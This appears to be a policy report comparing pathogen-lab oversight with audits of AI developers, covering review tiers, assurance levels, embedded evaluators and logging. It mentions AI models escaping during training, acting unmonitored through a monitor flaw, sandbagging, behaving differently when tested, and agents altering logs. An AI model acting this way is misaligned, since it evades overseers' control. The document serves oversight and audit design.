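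Outsiders also know about the decision mainly from what OpenAI told journalists. They can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a slightly better one would have passed. A single cancellation doesn't show how many unsafe models the tests would miss, just as one failed ventilation test doesn't show how many faults go undetected.

The decision also came late in the model's development. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches happened during internal tests, and the September escape during training. A strict standard for release protects customers, but a model may work on the company's own systems for months before it reaches that stage.

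## Which ways of checking laboratories would work at AI developers?

Researchers were comparing dangerous pathogens with advanced AI well before the incidents of 2026. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) asked in *Catching bugs* what an AI regulator could learn from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). Governments had not yet decided how to regulate AI. The two wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and drew on published evaluations and on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the program.

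### Lessons from the select agent program

Most licensing rules apply when a company sells a product, but a laboratory must register with FSAP before it may hold a select agent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya saw this as a precedent for licensing the development of high-risk AI models, because someone could steal a model, or the model could behave dangerously, before its release. They judged registration effective partly because FSAP had suspended or revoked some registrations, which is weak evidence on its own. Their figures on restricted experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs, are more persuasive. From 2014 through 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests, of which 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment. The regulator refused eight of these experiments before they began because they could have made a human disease harder to control.

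Anderson-Samways and Acharya also concluded that government inspectors can oversee a highly technical field if they receive continuous training and outside advice. They doubted this would be as easy for AI, where private salaries are much higher.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly criticised FSAP for relying on lists. A checklist works well for a known hazard with known precautions, such as plague, but FSAP's list leaves out pathogens that someone might engineer in the future. In AI, a developer that knows the test questions can also train its model to pass them. They therefore wanted regulators to keep such tests secret, change them often and combine them with an assessment of each model's particular risks. They accepted that these assessments might be unreliable too. In 2010, the National Research Council had found that it would be many decades before anyone could predict a pathogen's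 dangers from its genome with enough certainty for regulation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argued that if AI capabilities are as hard to predict, governments may need to slow or pause development until the assessments improve.

Three years later, governments have adopted only some of these lessons. The laws in California, New York and the EU don't require a license to train a model. The EU's AI Office comes closest to a federal inspector, while California leaves risk assessment largely to the companies.

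Anderson-Samways and Acharya also feared that strict rules on development would come only after a "warning shot", as FSAP's had. After the incidents of 2026, the federal government chose a voluntary agreement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in September to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. California went further and sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a failure, but routine checking still depends mostly on private reviewers invited by the companies.

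### Reviewing whether a company follows its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a third-party reviewer could check whether a company follows its safety framework. It distinguishes this from reviewing whether the framework is adequate, since a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review compliance at AI developers. The four largest accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect sensitive information, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand advanced AI but are weaker at reviewing compliance and protecting sensitive information. No kind of firm rated highly in both areas, so the researchers suggest pairing an accounting firm with AI specialists.

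They also sorted the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers, each of which has a rough equivalent in a laboratory.

| Evidence | Examples at an AI developer | Laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, published reports | Registration forms, lines of authority |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Written procedures, training records |
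| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, following a task from start to finish | Watching people at the bench |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, tests of models and live systems | Pressure logs, simulated fan failures |

The reviewer then has to turn broad promises into something measurable. In one example, a company promises that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. The company could turn this promise into specific controls, such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of the controls. Using specific controls makes the review more consistent, but it can recreate the problem with laboratory checklists, because a company can meet the first control by naming two people who do very little monitoring.

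Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of the review, which companies can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
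| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay to its plans | Delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist version, because careful and careless companies both have organization charts and board minutes, and both would probably pass. It might help a company prepare for a more serious review, but the public announcement could give a false impression of safety. The comprehensive version is much better because the reviewer would see logs and watch how people work.

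Staff can prepare for a yearly review and may follow the rules more closely around that time. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review triggered by an event, such as a planned release, could make this an advantage, because staff would take the most care when the risk was greatest. A release-triggered review would help less with a model that the company uses internally for months before release, unless the start of internal use also triggered a review.

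### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader system in January 2026, in which auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute called AVERI to promote such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

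The proposal covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a well-protected public product while staff use a less restricted version internally. The company might also change a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. The Hugging Face incident, six months after the paper appeared, began in such a gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

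Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, selected documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
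| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Careless practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; deliberate fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
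| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works day to day, as a regulator does when reading a laboratory's compliance report. Auditors begin to see daily practice for themselves only at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

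The cost estimates are very uncertain, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. Even $5 million a year would be less than 1% of revenue for a company above California's $500 million revenue threshold. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which now assess AI developers and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal, so evidence from actual audits would be valuable.

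### What reviewers have done so far

METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR could learn more from this material than an outsider could from the published report, but all of it came from Anthropic.

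For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a model release, so it can cover models that customers have never seen. The companies approved which non-public information METR could publish.

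From July 21 to August 11, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system on its premises. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents act unmonitored. A description of the system would probably not have revealed these weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. FSAP, by contrast, returns to laboratories to check that they have corrected past problems. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any removals.

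METR has since obtained better terms at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

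In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

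These investigations are serious, but OpenAI's four assignments mainly concern models and technical safeguards. None is a general review of whether managers and staff follow the company's safety framework.

### Observers, surprise visits and logs

Resident inspectors like those at US nuclear plants are a more realistic option for AI developers than for most laboratories, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. METR already has six employees at Anthropic, more than the minimum number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but they have no legal power to enter without the company's permission.

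Even long-term observers may see better behavior than usual, as the hygiene specialist in the German intensive care unit apparently did. AI models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Evaluators therefore look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, and need tests that resemble ordinary work.

Surprise visits probably matter less at AI developers than at laboratories. Anderson-Samways and Acharya noted that a model trained to pass a particular test may pass it whenever the inspector arrives. Staff also gain little by behaving well only on the day of the visit if an auditor can read six months of logs. Surprise visits are still useful for checking whether monitors are running at that moment, or whether a data center contains undeclared equipment.

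AI developers have the clearest advantage over laboratories in logging. A laboratory's pressure log shows that the ventilation worked but reveals little about how researchers handled samples. When an AI agent writes code or opens a website, software can record the action itself. An auditor can also rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, while an inspector cannot replay a past culture transfer. Cryptographic timestamps would show whether anyone had changed the records later. But an agent with enough access might alter a log before the company timestamps it, so the company has to store logs where its agents cannot change them.

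Incident reports don't include the total number of tasks performed, so developers could also use their logs to publish the number of incidents per million agent tasks. Readers would still need to interpret this rate carefully, because some tasks, such as testing a cyberattack, are much riskier than others, such as summarizing a document.

### Whistleblowers and the choice of auditor

Logs do not record everything, so auditors also need employees to speak freely. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially from a release. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear rules about what staff may tell a reviewer.

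A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why the rules matter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but even if the two are wrong about why they were fired, staff who believe them may tell the next reviewer less.

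Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient. Developers currently choose their own reviewers, as factories in Gujarat normally do. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares a market for AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could switch to a more lenient agency if they disliked the rating. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that an assessor may own shares in the company or hope to work there later.

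Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues go further by requiring that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors, like the American board that oversees financial auditors. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be a good addition, but random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from.

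### What makes AI harder to check

Those auditors are scarce. Money is becoming less of a constraint for at least one organization, METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but experienced staff take longer to find. Auditors must also protect what they learn. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information.

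Trade secrets cause a related difficulty, since an auditor may need the details a company keeps secret about how it trains a model to judge the model's risks. Laboratories face this conflict too, but FSAP's inspectors have a legal right to copy records. An AI evaluator usually has to negotiate for access.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the BMBL, the biosafety manual that inspectors use as a common reference. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI has tried to fill part of this gap. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is reasonable when a flaw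 could help attackers, but a company should not be the main author of the rules for its own inspection.

Even a good standard would become outdated quickly, because an AI developer can change its models and safeguards every week. An audit would need to list the versions and settings it covered and expire when they changed. The science of testing is also unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

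### Checking one claim

This example, with invented figures, shows how an auditor could combine these methods. A developer says it tested every model before internal use, and the auditor wants to check this claim for the past six months.

She first has to settle what the claim means. "Every model" could cover only major versions, or also the many variants staff adapt for particular jobs. "Tested" could mean two weeks of attempts to provoke dangerous behavior or a ten-minute automatic check. A company could make the claim true by choosing narrow definitions afterwards, so she writes down the definitions before she starts checking, following the safety framework where it is clear.

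She starts with the logs of the computers that run models for employees, because an untested model would not be on the company's list of tested models. Each model file has its own cryptographic hash, so she can recognize a model even if someone has renamed it. The logs show that 400 versions answered at least one request from staff. Because the records are digital, she can check all 400 against the testing records. Twelve are missing from those records, and another nine were in use before their tests finished, so the claim is false for at least 21 versions, or about 5%.

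The other 379 have records of a completed test, but the tests may have been poor. The auditor picks 60 at random, confirms that each tested version matches the one in use, reads the original results and repeats some of the tests. If 19 of the 379 tests were seriously defective, she would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only four were defective, she would miss all four about half the time. One of those four could be a test of the company's most dangerous model, so she also checks every test of the most capable models.

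Then she interviews researchers she chose herself, without their managers. She asks how they got access to the last new model they used, and what happens when there is a long wait for testing. One mentions a separate group of computers where his team tries out unfinished models. These computers do not send records to the central log, so their models were never among the 400, and a larger sample would not have included them.

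She could look for other gaps by comparing the company's total computing power with the amount accounted for in the logs. This is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to matter mainly at the higher assurance levels. An auditor at AAL-1 might have received only the company's list and a few interviews. At AAL-2 she would have had samples of the logs, and at AAL-3 she would have had the authority to follow the trail to any computer.

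She can now report which versions were not tested on time, how many records she examined and which computers she could not check. Even if she finds no late or missing tests, the testing itself can cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face.

### Biosafety certificates for access to AI models

Laboratory oversight may also become a direct part of AI safety. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, proposes that users obtain a biosafety certification or assurance before getting access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. GovAI expects AI to let more people attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and people in poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but have little biosafety expertise.

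The rule would probably keep out many people who have no suitable laboratory. But it would miss whatever certification misses, so a laboratory could qualify even if its staff opened centrifuges on the bench.

Access to the model could then increase the risk. At the rate Kim and colleagues measured for experienced volunteers, a laboratory doing 10,000 manipulations a year would make about 40 small errors. If AI helped the laboratory plan three times as many experiments, it would make about 120, and its certificate would not show the increase.

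A better rule would also require evidence of practice, such as observed audits and incident rates per hour of work. GovAI's proposed registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses could supply some of this if it recorded how much work each laboratory did. The AI developer might also notice some violations itself. If a laboratory certified only for BSL-2 repeatedly asked a model for help with growing a BSL-3 pathogen, the developer could ask the certifying body to investigate. Such requests would not prove that anyone had done the experiment, and laboratories would want limits on who could read them.
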